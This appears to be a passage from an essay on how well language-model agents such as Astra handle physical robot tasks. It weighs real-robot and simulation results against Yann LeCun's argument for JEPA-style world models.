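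Much of the difficulty of physical experiments doesn't show up in simulation. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gave Astra up to ten times the usual number of steps on the simulated benchmark RoboDojo, and its success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9%. On real robots, the hardware limited how long Astra could keep trying. Both attempts to collect flowers ended when a robot's torso overheated, and a finger joint reached 62 °C. Some mistakes were permanent even in simulation. When a cup tipped over while Astra was filling it, Astra stood it up and went on pouring, but couldn't recover the spilled liquid.

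Craik's argument for trying out actions in a model first is much stronger in the physical world than in software, but real trials can still teach an agent. Lu and colleagues had Astra try to solve a Rubik's Cube with two robot arms over three sessions, saving written lessons about how to hold the cube and turn a single layer. It failed in the first session and succeeded in the next two, and the average time per completed turn fell from 17 minutes to 8 and then 3. The last cube needed 25 turns and the one before it needed 5, so one-off tasks such as inspecting the cube added less time to the last average. A person also provided guidance and reset the scene between sessions.

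Agents can do some of the experimenting in simulation first. In another of Lu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 programmed a real robot with or without a skill that ASPIRE had learned in simulation on a different robot. With the skill, the robot lifted a drink can in 19 of 20 trials instead of 13, and GPT-5.5 used about a tenth as many tokens. The robot also opened and closed a drawer in 11 of 20 trials, compared with none without the skill, so what ASPIRE had learned evidently applied outside the simulator too.

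### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun doubts that language models can get very far with physical tasks. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said the next breakthrough in AI would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), which relays a report in The Korea Herald. He thinks predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but most information about the real world is much less predictable. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while there are still no fully self-driving cars and no robots that can do a task without being trained for it.

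LeCun's alternative is a world model that learns physical and causal rules and predicts the results of actions. His approach, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, doesn't try to predict every pixel of the next image. An encoder φ turns each observation into a shorter description, and a predictor f learns to make

f(φ(o), a) ≈ φ(o′)

Zhu calls this a latent-space model, as opposed to an observation-space model, which predicts the next observation, o′, itself. If a robot pushes a glass off a table, the model should predict that the glass will break but not where each shard will land. Lu, Lin and colleagues made their agents pay less attention to unpredictable order numbers on web pages for a similar reason. Training has to prevent φ from giving every observation the same description, which would make predictions perfect but useless.

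Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is betting $1.03 billion on world models. It also reports that recent papers from his circle found current JEPA models to be brittle.

Working as a coding agent, Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects with real robots, with no demonstrations and no training for the particular robot or task. An OpenAI employee also had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Williams (2026) called the results after five iterations "astonishingly good" in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. LeCun's remark about untrained robots is therefore too strong, unless OpenAI trained Astra on a lot of robot data, which outsiders can't check.

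His objection fits Astra's failures better. On the same real robots, Astra inserted a plug in none of 11 trials and, on one robot, folded cloth in two of four. 母 (2026) reports in *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* that the robotics founder Xu Huazhe, whose company tested Astra, found it could pick up a chopstick but not use one to push things around. Xu thinks Astra can recognize an object and reach it but has not learned how objects respond to force. Poor camera views and slow reactions could also cause some of these failures.

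Success doesn't prove that the language model predicts physics either. Part of the knowledge may be in its tools. In the radio example, the route planner detected that the robot would hit the table, and the agent only had to read the error. An agent can also avoid predicting much by making a small movement and looking again, as Brooks recommended. Agents worked this way in 61% of the attempts that Wang and colleagues sampled from their sensor-only setting. When the simulated world kept moving while the agent thought, Astra solved 17 of 54 tasks instead of 23, and Opus 5.5 solved 4 instead of 10.

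Some solutions do suggest physical insight. One LIBERO-PRO task is to put a book under a shelf that is too low for a hand holding the book upright. Opus 5.5 wrote a program that knocks the book flat and pushes it underneath, which worked in 68% of trials. People in the recorded demonstrations tilt the book and slide it in, so the program didn't copy their method. But Opus could debug the program in simulation, so it may have found the method by trial and error. None of these robot studies tests LeCun's claim directly, which would require asking an agent, before it acts, to predict where a pushed or dropped object will end up, and comparing its predictions with those of a JEPA model.

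A coding agent might also build the missing part itself. One of Wang and colleagues' tasks is a football match in which the agent controls two humanoid robots joint by joint. When agents had a graphics processor and reinforcement learning software, most trained a neural network to control the robots, and they won four of 20 attempts, all with trained networks. Without these tools, they wrote the walking movements by hand and lost or drew all 20. The version with the processor also included an example of how to train, so the hardware may not explain the whole difference. These networks are also not world models, because they choose each joint's next movement but can't predict where the ball will go.
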